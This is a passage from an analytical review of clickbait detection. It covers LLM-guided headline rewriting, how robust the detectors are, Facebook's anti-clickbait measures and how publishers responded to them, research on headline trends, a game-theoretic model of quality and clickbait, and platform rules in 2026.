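A better test would count only the rewrites that the detector passes and readers still consider clickbait. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) provides a rubric that could guide those readers by separating clickbait from legitimate uses of each device. A headline can legitimately leave out a detail if it keeps the article's central claim, but withholding essential facts is clickbait. A question is legitimate if it raises a real uncertainty, but not if it implies a false premise or exaggerates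 the stakes. To make these judgements, readers would need the article and a narrow definition of clickbait like that of Mordecki and colleagues, whose annotators agreed far more often than those in the Clickbait Challenge.

### When the rewriter can see the score

Aperstein and colleagues built the rubric for a program that makes headlines more engaging without turning them into clickbait. As a language model writes a headline, two smaller models score each possible next word. One rewards chosen devices, such as a question, and the other penalises words that make the headline look like clickbait. In simplified form, the program favours the word *y* with the highest value of

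$$\log p(y)+a\,E(y)-b\,C(y)$$

where *p(y)* is the language model's own probability for the word, *E* is the engagement score, *C* is the clickbait score, and *a* and *b* set how much each score counts.

The program is meant for honest editors, but a publisher trying to evade a detector would also want headlines that attract clicks and have low clickbait scores. The published examples show that the penalty does not always prevent clickbait. For a story about a $450 million Pentagon contract, the program without the penalty produced a question about what was behind the investment. With the penalty, it produced "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which leaves out the amount and adds a loaded question. A story about Arctic drilling became "Frozen ambitions stall in Washington's fiscal freeze", which does not mention drilling.

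These are only a few examples. Aperstein and colleagues leave human ratings to future work, and they did not test the finished headlines on a separate detector. Still, the examples show how a rewriter with access to a clickbait score can pass the detector without informing the reader.

### Testing with random edits

No defence discussed in the rest of this section has faced a writer who can see the detector's verdict and try again.

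Chawla and colleagues tested ClickGuard by altering headlines at random. They added typos, replaced words with synonyms, removed very common words, deleted words and shuffled the word order. The detector's estimated probability of clickbait changed by an average of 0.066 for synonyms and up to 0.079 for shuffled words. The estimate from a version that used only counts of punctuation and parts of speech changed by 0.42 to 0.48, so combining the counts with BERT made the detector much more stable.

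A small average change can hide large changes to a few headlines. If one headline in ten moved by 0.7 and the rest did not move, the average would be 0.07, but a tenth of the verdicts might change. The edits were also random, whereas an evader would target the features that count against a headline. Hotoğlu and colleagues found that the choice of words to alter made a large difference to email filters. A formal rewrite would change many of ClickGuard's most important features at once, so the test is little guide to how well the detector would perform on the rewrites that fooled DeBERTa.

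### Training on manufactured headlines

Detector builders can also use language models to produce clickbait for training. Aperstein and colleagues took real Reuters headlines as neutral examples and had GPT-4o-mini turn each into clickbait using up to three devices from the rubric. A BERT classifier trained on these headlines scored above 0.99 at separating the two classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers acknowledge that such a high score is to be expected with data this controlled.

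All the neutral headlines came from Reuters and all the clickbait came from GPT-4o-mini, so the classifier may have learned to tell those two sources apart. Contrasting Wikinews with BuzzFeed has the same flaw. If the neutral headlines included some that a language model had reworded, the classifier couldn't rely on that difference. To prepare it for evasion, the builders could also add disguised clickbait like the second pool headline, if people confirmed the labels.

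Nofar and colleagues used a similar method with ten tactics, including curiosity gaps, exaggeration, ambiguous references and unfinished stories. Their trained BERT classifier reached an F1 score of 0.91 on the manufactured headlines, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.40 and 0.47, with or without a few examples in the prompt. Prompted models did much better on the real headlines that Michaluk and colleagues used, scoring up to 0.84. BERT's advantage on manufactured headlines may therefore come partly from training on the same generator's style.

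### Labelling the tactic

Both teams also trained classifiers to identify the tactic a headline uses. A label such as "withholds a key fact" could help an editor more than "clickbait" alone, because it shows what to fix. It would also help an evader by showing which tactic to disguise next.

Each training label records the tactic requested in the language model's prompt, but the resulting headline did not always use it. In one of Aperstein and colleagues' examples, the instruction to use a list or superlative produced "The dramatic truth behind migrant stowaways caught on a ferry", which contains neither. In another, the instruction to withhold essential details produced a headline about a "shocking delay in debt limit", which reveals the main news. Their classifier recognised lists and curiosity gaps fairly consistently, but sensationalism and ambiguous references less consistently.

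### Posts disguised with harmless content

Yu and colleagues studied posts that combine a headline, a picture and a linked article. They describe creators who replace some of the obvious bait with harmless text or images, much as spammers add good words. A detector that has learned to associate such content with honest posts may then let the clickbait through.

Their remedy is to look for evidence that stays reliable in different settings, which they call scenarios. Suppose beach photos usually accompany honest posts about travel but clickbait about celebrities. A detector that relies on the photo will do well in one scenario and badly in the other. Yu and colleagues multiply each post's features by a mask *m*, a set of weights that can suppress any of them, and choose the mask that minimises

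$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\left(L_s+\alpha\lVert\nabla L_s\rVert^2\right)+\beta\lVert m\rVert^2$$

Here *S* is the set of scenarios and *L<sub>s</sub>* is the detector's error in scenario *s*. The gradient term, ∇*L<sub>s</sub>*, is zero when no small adjustment would improve the detector for that scenario, so the formula penalises a detector that suits some scenarios at the expense of others. The last term limits the size of the weights, and *α* and *β* set the strength of the two penalties. A program finds the scenarios without labels by starting with random groups of posts and moving posts between them until the groups stop changing. A second step recovers features that are useful only within a particular scenario and discards the rest as noise.

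| Collection | Best earlier detector | Yu and colleagues' detector | Loss of accuracy without the reliable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram fashion posts | 85.6% | 88.8% | 5.6 points |
| Clickbait Challenge tweets | 88.7% | 92.8% | 7.2 points |
| Fake and real news | 88.0% | 91.6% | 6.6 points |

The last column supports the method, because removing the search for reliable features lowered accuracy more than removing any other part. But the third collection is labelled for false news, not clickbait. The accuracy figures also cover all posts, so they do not show how well the detector handled disguised ones.

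Yu and colleagues also inspected 500 test posts from each collection and classed 23% to 27% as disguised clickbait. The figure was 26% for the Clickbait Challenge tweets, although only 24% of that whole collection is clickbait of any kind. The 26% may be a share of the clickbait posts alone, or the test set may have contained a higher proportion of clickbait than the whole collection. If the test set did, the detector's accuracy is not comparable with results from the original challenge.

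These posts predate the detector. A creator who knew about it could look for harmless content that the detector still counts as evidence against clickbait. The method makes that search harder by ignoring evidence that works only in some settings, but it can learn what to ignore only from the settings in its training data.

### Comparing the headline with the article

A publisher can reword a headline in seconds, but this leaves the article unchanged, and a detector can check that too. Biyani, Tsioutsiouliklis and Blackmer (2016), in *8 Amazing Secrets for Getting More Clicks*, found that informal writing on the linked page was a strong sign of clickbait, and their detector had an F1 score of 0.75. A publisher can also use a language model to make the article more formal, but this means rewriting more text and may put off the site's readers.

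Other detectors check whether the headline matches the article. Pujahari and Sisodia used this check to find "headline cloning", in which a site copies a normal headline and puts it above different content. No detector that reads only headlines could catch this, because the copied headline is identical to an honest one. Pujahari and Sisodia's program compared the headline's keywords with the article and flagged 831 cases, but only 52% of them were clickbait. Yu and colleagues also compare the article with the headline and the picture.

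Measuring the similarity between a headline and its article works best when the article is about something else. It is much less useful when the headline withholds information. "Council Announces Major Decision on Future of Local Pool" would closely match an article about the council and its pool, perhaps as closely as a headline that stated the decision would. To tell the two headlines apart, a detector has to check whether each one contains the article's main point.

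Reading the article also takes time. *Clickbait detection* (2026) argues that many detectors are unsuitable for everyday use because they depend on full articles, and it favours fast judgements based on the headline. A social media platform could reduce the work by analysing each article once and reusing the result for everyone who sees the link.

A clickbait spoiler, a short summary that gives away what the headline withholds, could supply the missing check. *ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that shares its name with Chawla and colleagues' detector. The extension marks suspicious headlines before the reader clicks, and uses GPT-4o-mini to write a one- or two-sentence spoiler once the article is open. Its classifier missed 10% of clickbait in testing and wrongly flagged 7.5% of ordinary headlines, so a disguised headline might well go unmarked.

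The spoiler comes from the article, so rewording the headline does not change it. For the pool story, the spoiler would be that the pool is closing until May for repairs. That is nearly everything that matters to someone who has read only the disguised headline, but it adds nothing to the cured one. A detector could measure how much the spoiler adds to a headline, but Michaluk and colleagues use it only to inform readers.

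## Platform rules against clickbait and how publishers responded

Between 2014 and 2017, Facebook tried to identify clickbait both by a headline's wording and by what readers did after clicking. It demoted clickbait posts, showing them to fewer people instead of removing them. Facebook explained each new signal in its announcements but gave no figures for how much clickbait it caught or how many honest headlines it demoted by mistake.

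### Facebook's measures from 2014 to 2017

According to *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014), clickbait did well on Facebook because posts that attracted many clicks rose in the News Feed, the ranked list of posts that each user sees. Yet users surveyed by Facebook preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. In August 2014, Facebook therefore added two signals. One was how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking a link, because a quick return suggested disappointment. The other compared clicks with likes, comments and shares. If two posts each got 1,000 clicks, but one got 100 likes and the other got 10, the post with 10 likes looked more like clickbait.

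Rewording a headline had little direct effect on these signals, because they depended on how readers reacted to the article. But a publisher could keep readers longer by burying the answer near the end and get more likes by asking for them. The signals also measured whether readers were disappointed, not whether the headline withheld information, so a clickbait headline on an absorbing article would pass. The trade publication Digiday pointed out the opposite risk, that Facebook would punish publishers who deliver news efficiently. A reader who learns the day's dollar price in five seconds and returns to Facebook may be satisfied.

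Two years later, Facebook acknowledged that publishers were still relying on clickbait. *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) describes a classifier that learned from tens of thousands of labelled headlines. Staff checked whether each headline withheld information needed to understand what the article was about, and whether it exaggerated the article misleadingly. The system then identified phrases common in clickbait and absent from other headlines, much as many spam filters do. Facebook demoted links from web domains and Pages (the accounts of publishers and other organisations) that consistently posted clickbait, and lifted the penalty if they stopped.

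A publisher could get past this classifier by avoiding the stock phrases while still withholding the news, as in "Council Announces Major Decision on Future of Local Pool". Because the penalty applied only to consistent offenders, a publisher could also mix clickbait with ordinary headlines, just as Twitter spammers diluted their links with harmless tweets.

In May 2017, Facebook began to judge individual posts as well as Pages and domains, so ordinary headlines no longer protected the clickbait posted alongside them. *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) also reports that Facebook now used separate signals for headlines that withhold information and headlines that exaggerate, because it found that this detected both better. The two kinds use different language. One of Facebook's examples withholds what happened by saying that a woman looked under her couch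 cushions "And Saw THIS", while another openly claims that ginger tea is the secret to everlasting youth. The new system still looked for telltale phrases, so clickbait in sober wording could get past it.

The following month, Facebook also limited the reach of people who frequently shared links to clickbait, according to Fortune's *Facebook Is Changing Its News Feed Algorithm Again* (2017). Rewording would not help them avoid the limit, but spreading their links over more accounts might.

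The December 2017 measure targeted engagement bait, posts that urge people to like, share or comment. Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, give the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Snopes (2017) lists other types from the same announcement, including posts that use Facebook's reaction buttons as a poll or offer a chance to win a prize for sharing. Facebook trained a model on hundreds of thousands of categorised posts and exempted requests for help or advice, such as appeals to find a missing child. It demoted individual posts at once, but phased in a stricter penalty for repeat offenders over several weeks to give publishers time to adapt.

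Engagement bait exploits signals like the ones Facebook introduced in 2014. If likes and comments count as evidence that readers were satisfied, a publisher gains by asking for them. The 2014 measure can't be the only cause of engagement bait, because the feed also rewarded engagement in other ways. A publisher could comply with the rule against engagement bait by provoking replies without requesting them, for instance by making a claim many readers would want to dispute. Facebook extended the rule to comments in November 2018 and to speech in videos in January 2019. These extensions suggest that some publishers had moved the bait to places the model didn't check, but Facebook does not give this as the reason.

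### German newspapers on Facebook

Jönköping University's *Fascinating discovery* (2021) summarises a study by Lischka and Garz of how publishers behaved during these changes. The researchers collected more than 2 million Facebook posts and tweets that 37 German newspapers published between January 2013 and June 2017. Freelance coders labelled 20,000 posts and 20,000 tweets, and classifiers trained on these labels estimated the probability that each message was clickbait.

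On Facebook, the average probability of clickbait rose from about 5% in 2013 to about 7% towards the end of 2016, then levelled off or fell. Facebook's 2014 action against clickbait made no detectable difference to the trend. After its 2016 action, the trend turned downwards, but clickbait remained more common than it had been before August 2014. Lischka and Garz suggest that the signals Facebook used in 2014 may have been too crude to identify clickbait, so newspapers may not have lost any reach.

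The same newspapers' tweets showed no similar rise and fall. This is some evidence against a general change in newsroom taste, although Twitter had a different audience. The data end only 11 months after the 2016 measure, too soon to test the later ones.

Using a classifier to measure the response has a more basic problem. Lischka and Garz's classifier relied on phrases, punctuation and pronouns, much like the kind of system Facebook had just introduced. If newspapers had only replaced the telltale phrases with sober ones, the researchers' classifier, like Facebook's, could have recorded an improvement. The human coders may have recognised some disguised clickbait, but the classifier could learn only from features it could count. The downward trend is therefore good evidence that newspapers changed their wording, but weaker evidence that they withheld less information.

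Lischka and Garz compare the newsrooms to a food manufacturer who adds more and more of a cheap ingredient to find out how much is too much. Clickbait brings in likes and shares until readers tire of it. Newsrooms don't know where that point is, so each adjusts how much clickbait it publishes according to the response. In the study's data, likes and shares increased with the probability of clickbait up to about 21% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter, then declined. The university's summary extends this to clicks, which the study did not measure. Few newspapers came near 21% on Facebook, so the evidence for a decline there depends on a handful that used clickbait heavily.

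Newspapers posted more clickbait after it had done well, but the effect was small. The average newspaper's clickbait got 4,712 likes and shares a month on Facebook. Doubling that number predicts an increase of only about 0.07 percentage points in the probability of clickbait the next month.

Newspapers with more clickbait than the median also tended to cut back the following month, which Lischka and Garz interpret as newsrooms adjusting to one another. Some would have cut back anyway, because an ordinary month usually follows an unusually high one. The tendency to cut back weakened after both Facebook measures, so the rules may have made newspapers less alike.

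These figures don't show why newspapers published what they did. Earlier research that Lischka and Garz cite found that social media editors felt they had to optimise their content for platforms. Those accounts are evidence of intent, but not of how much the headlines changed.

### Two decades of headlines

*The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) covers a much longer period, with about 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades. Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word each year. They became more negative and more likely to contain verbs, pronouns and question words such as "why". In 2000, about half of *The New York Times*'s headlines were noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", but these became less common. On many features, news headlines moved towards those of Upworthy, a site known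 for clickbait, and away from the titles of scientific papers. The trends were similar at outlets of higher and lower journalistic quality.

Some of the features the study counted also appear in informative headlines, so its results do not mean that headlines withhold more than they used to. A full sentence with a verb, for example, often tells the reader more than a noun phrase.

The study also cannot separate adaptation to platforms from other causes. Headlines have more room online than in print, publishers can test several versions to see which gets the most clicks, and informal writing has become more common generally. The only explanatory variable in the statistical models was the year, which combines all these changes. The Max Planck Society's *Journalism* quotes Nickl as saying that successful features can spread without writers or readers being aware of it, so even if headlines did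 adapt to platforms, the adaptation may not have been deliberate.

Upworthy shows more clearly how a publisher could depend on a ranking signal. Nickl and colleagues recount that its long, teasing headlines flooded Facebook in 2013, when the feed favoured posts that got many clicks. When Facebook gave more weight to other kinds of engagement, Upworthy became less visible and its business faltered. Upworthy is only one case, and most publishers depended less on a single style.

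The long-run drift also affects detectors. If ordinary news now uses more pronouns and question words, those features are weaker evidence of clickbait than they used to be, and a classifier trained on old headlines may flag honest headlines more often. Nickl and colleagues give a similar warning about detectors that use style to identify misinformation.

News events may also change how much clickbait appears. McCutcheon and Brogly (2024), in *Interrupted time series analysis of clickbait on worldwide news websites, 2016-2023*, ran a detector on 451 million links and headings from 26,212 news sites. The average clickbait score declined slightly before the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2020 US election, and rose slightly afterwards. These trends were statistically significant but smaller than 0.01 a year on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the events fell in the same year, the analysis can't show which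 of them mattered, if any did. The launch of ChatGPT had no detectable effect, but only seven months of data followed it.

A later change in Facebook's ranking makes comparisons over long periods even harder. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, examined 5.2 million posts from 40 US news organisations. Reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to a comparison group of shops, restaurants, sports leagues and entertainment companies rose. The news organisations had not posted less, and Talaga and colleagues attribute the fall to Meta, Facebook's parent company, demoting news in general. A publisher that changed its headlines in those years may have been trying to recover lost readers, whether or not Facebook had ever classed its posts as clickbait.

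### A model of quality and clickbait

Facebook's rules treated clickbait as a fault of certain publishers, but a ranking system that rewards engagement gives every publisher a reason to use some. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse this incentive as a game. It resembles the strategic classification games described earlier, except that creators compete with one another for an audience. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality, *q*, and how much to use "gaming tricks" such as clickbait, *g*. In the simplest version, the reader's benefit *u*, the engagement *M* and the creator's cost *c* are

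$$u=q-\frac{g}{t}+\alpha,\qquad M=q+g,\qquad c=q+\gamma g$$

Here *t* is the reader's tolerance for clickbait, *α* is the benefit of content made with no effort, and *γ* is the cost of clickbait relative to quality, always less than 1. The platform shows each reader the item with the highest engagement score, leaving out any that would give that reader a negative benefit. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their item, and bears the cost of making it either way.

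Suppose *t* and *α* are both 1 and clickbait costs a tenth as much as quality. A creator who invests nothing in quality can add 1 unit of clickbait before readers reject the item, which gives an engagement score of 1 at a cost of 0.1. To score 2, the creator needs 0.5 units of quality and 1.5 of clickbait, at a cost of 0.65. Reaching the same score with quality alone would cost 2.

Quality and clickbait therefore rise together, because better content lets a creator add more clickbait without driving readers away. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for an equilibrium in which all readers have the same tolerance for clickbait. If tolerance varies, the result holds among items aimed at the same kind of reader. The model therefore predicts clickbait headlines on good articles, which might have passed Facebook's 2014 signals.

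In the model, the average quality of what people read falls as clickbait becomes more expensive. Competition drives creators to spend up to the value of the audience, so whatever they spend on clickbait leaves less for quality. With two creators and the values above, average quality is 0.67 when clickbait is free and 0.14 when it costs half as much as quality.

Higher quality does not necessarily benefit readers, though. When clickbait takes no effort to add, creators add it until the reader's benefit falls to zero. When it takes half as much effort as quality, the average benefit is about 0.08, so readers are slightly better off even though quality is much lower. Under random ranking, creators have no reason to invest in either, and readers get the full benefit of effortless content, which is 1 in this example. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement is always worse for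 readers than random ranking if all readers have the same tolerance and effortless content is worth something to them. If it is worth nothing, both rankings leave readers with zero benefit. If tolerance varies, either ranking can be better for readers.

Ranking by engagement can produce less total engagement than ranking by quality. If readers' tolerance for clickbait varies widely, each creator aims at a narrow group and has little reason to invest in quality. A platform can't observe quality directly, though, so it would have to estimate it, perhaps by asking some of its users.

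In the model, a rule like Facebook's could have two outcomes. If the platform recognises clickbait and demotes it, clickbait earns less and creators have less reason to use it. If publishers can disguise it, the rule mainly makes clickbait more expensive, and quality may fall while the ranking still rewards engagement.

The evidence that real content fits the model is limited. Immorlica and colleagues used ratings from 1,730 Twitter users. They treated an angry tone as the gaming trick and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in feeds that Twitter ranked by engagement. But likes are a form of engagement, and anger may attract them regardless of the tweet's quality. The model also assumes that readers can judge an item before consuming it, which clickbait is designed to prevent.

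### Platform rules in 2026

X, formerly Twitter, now removes users from the programme that pays creators a share of its revenue if they solicit engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies. It also refers their accounts to its policy team for suspension. Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, announced the rule in July, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026). Bier said that Grok, X's AI system, had become better at detecting these posts, but the report gives no error rates.

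A language model may recognise a request for replies however the user words it, which a list of phrases cannot do. But the rule covers only direct requests, so a user can still post something provocative and wait for replies. X also cuts off income from copied posts. If a user adds a watermark or an introduction to somebody else's video and reposts it, X now credits the paid views to the original uploader. Bier said X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in the latest payment cycle.

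Meta's current rules are broader than the examples it published in 2017. Facebook says in its guidance that it works to reduce clickbait and spam in the feed, according to the trade blog Revive Social. Under the anti-spam guidance for Facebook and Instagram, people should not collect likes, followers or shares artificially, or offer money or giveaways for engagement. The blog advises publishers to treat the 2017 categories as history, not as a full account of what Facebook penalises today.

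In January 2025, Meta also stopped demoting political and civic content. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news then recovered, especially for low-quality sources. Over the whole period from 2016, those sources also averaged the most reactions per post, 2,924 compared with 915 for high-quality sources. A publisher choosing a style by the reactions it drew would have had little reason to copy the high-quality sources.

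YouTube treats manipulating viewers to inflate engagement figures as spam. A channel that does this gets a warning or a strike, and YouTube may close it after three strikes within 90 days (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*). In October, YouTube began testing an alternative for some of the channels it was about to close. It locks the channel for 30 days, during which the owner can't upload but can edit or delete the offending videos and ask for a review. If the channel passes, YouTube unlocks it.

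### Publishing the criteria or keeping them secret

Facebook told publishers that headlines should not withhold necessary information or exaggerate, and gave examples of both. This guidance helps honest publishers comply. Facebook did not publish the phrases its classifier looked for or the weight of each one. Publishing those details would mostly help other publishers disguise what they are doing.

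Even a clear standard leaves some honest publishers unsure. After the May 2017 announcement, Social Media Today asked whether Facebook would object to a headline that reported a new Google system for identifying objects in photos and ended with "here's how it works". The headline gives the main news and withholds only the explanation, so it seems to meet the standard. A classifier based on phrases might demote it anyway, because clickbait often uses similar wording, and the publisher could not check in advance.

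Keeping the criteria secret slows evasion only until publishers work them out from their results. Each post's reach gives publishers some feedback, and large ones already compare different versions of a headline. Judging single posts, as Facebook did from May 2017, makes the criteria easier to work out because any penalty affects the post that caused it. A penalty on a whole Page reveals much less about which headlines to change. Reach also depends on the subject and the time of day, so a publisher needs many posts to isolate the effect of wording. Secrecy therefore puts small publishers, including honest ones, at a disadvantage because they have fewer posts to compare. They also have fewer staff to follow the rules Meta does announce, and Talaga and colleagues counted 399 policy announcements between 2016 and early 2025.

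Immorlica and colleagues argue for transparency on different grounds. If a platform publishes its ranking formula, creators can put their effort into quality instead of working out the formula. But in their model, clickbait that takes no effort raises quality without leaving readers any better off. Their argument also concerns a formula that rewards clickbait, so it does not extend to publishing a clickbait detector's features, which would help publishers keep a reward that the platform is trying to take away.

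Second chances involve a similar trade-off. YouTube's test lets an owner who broke the rules by mistake save the channel, but a dishonest owner who passes the review also learns how much they can get away with, though the 30-day lock makes this a slow way to learn. Because X publishes its limit, users know that one careless post will not end their income, but everyone else knows that they can solicit replies twice. X could keep the number private and publish only what counts as soliciting, but honest users would then not know how close they were to losing their pay.
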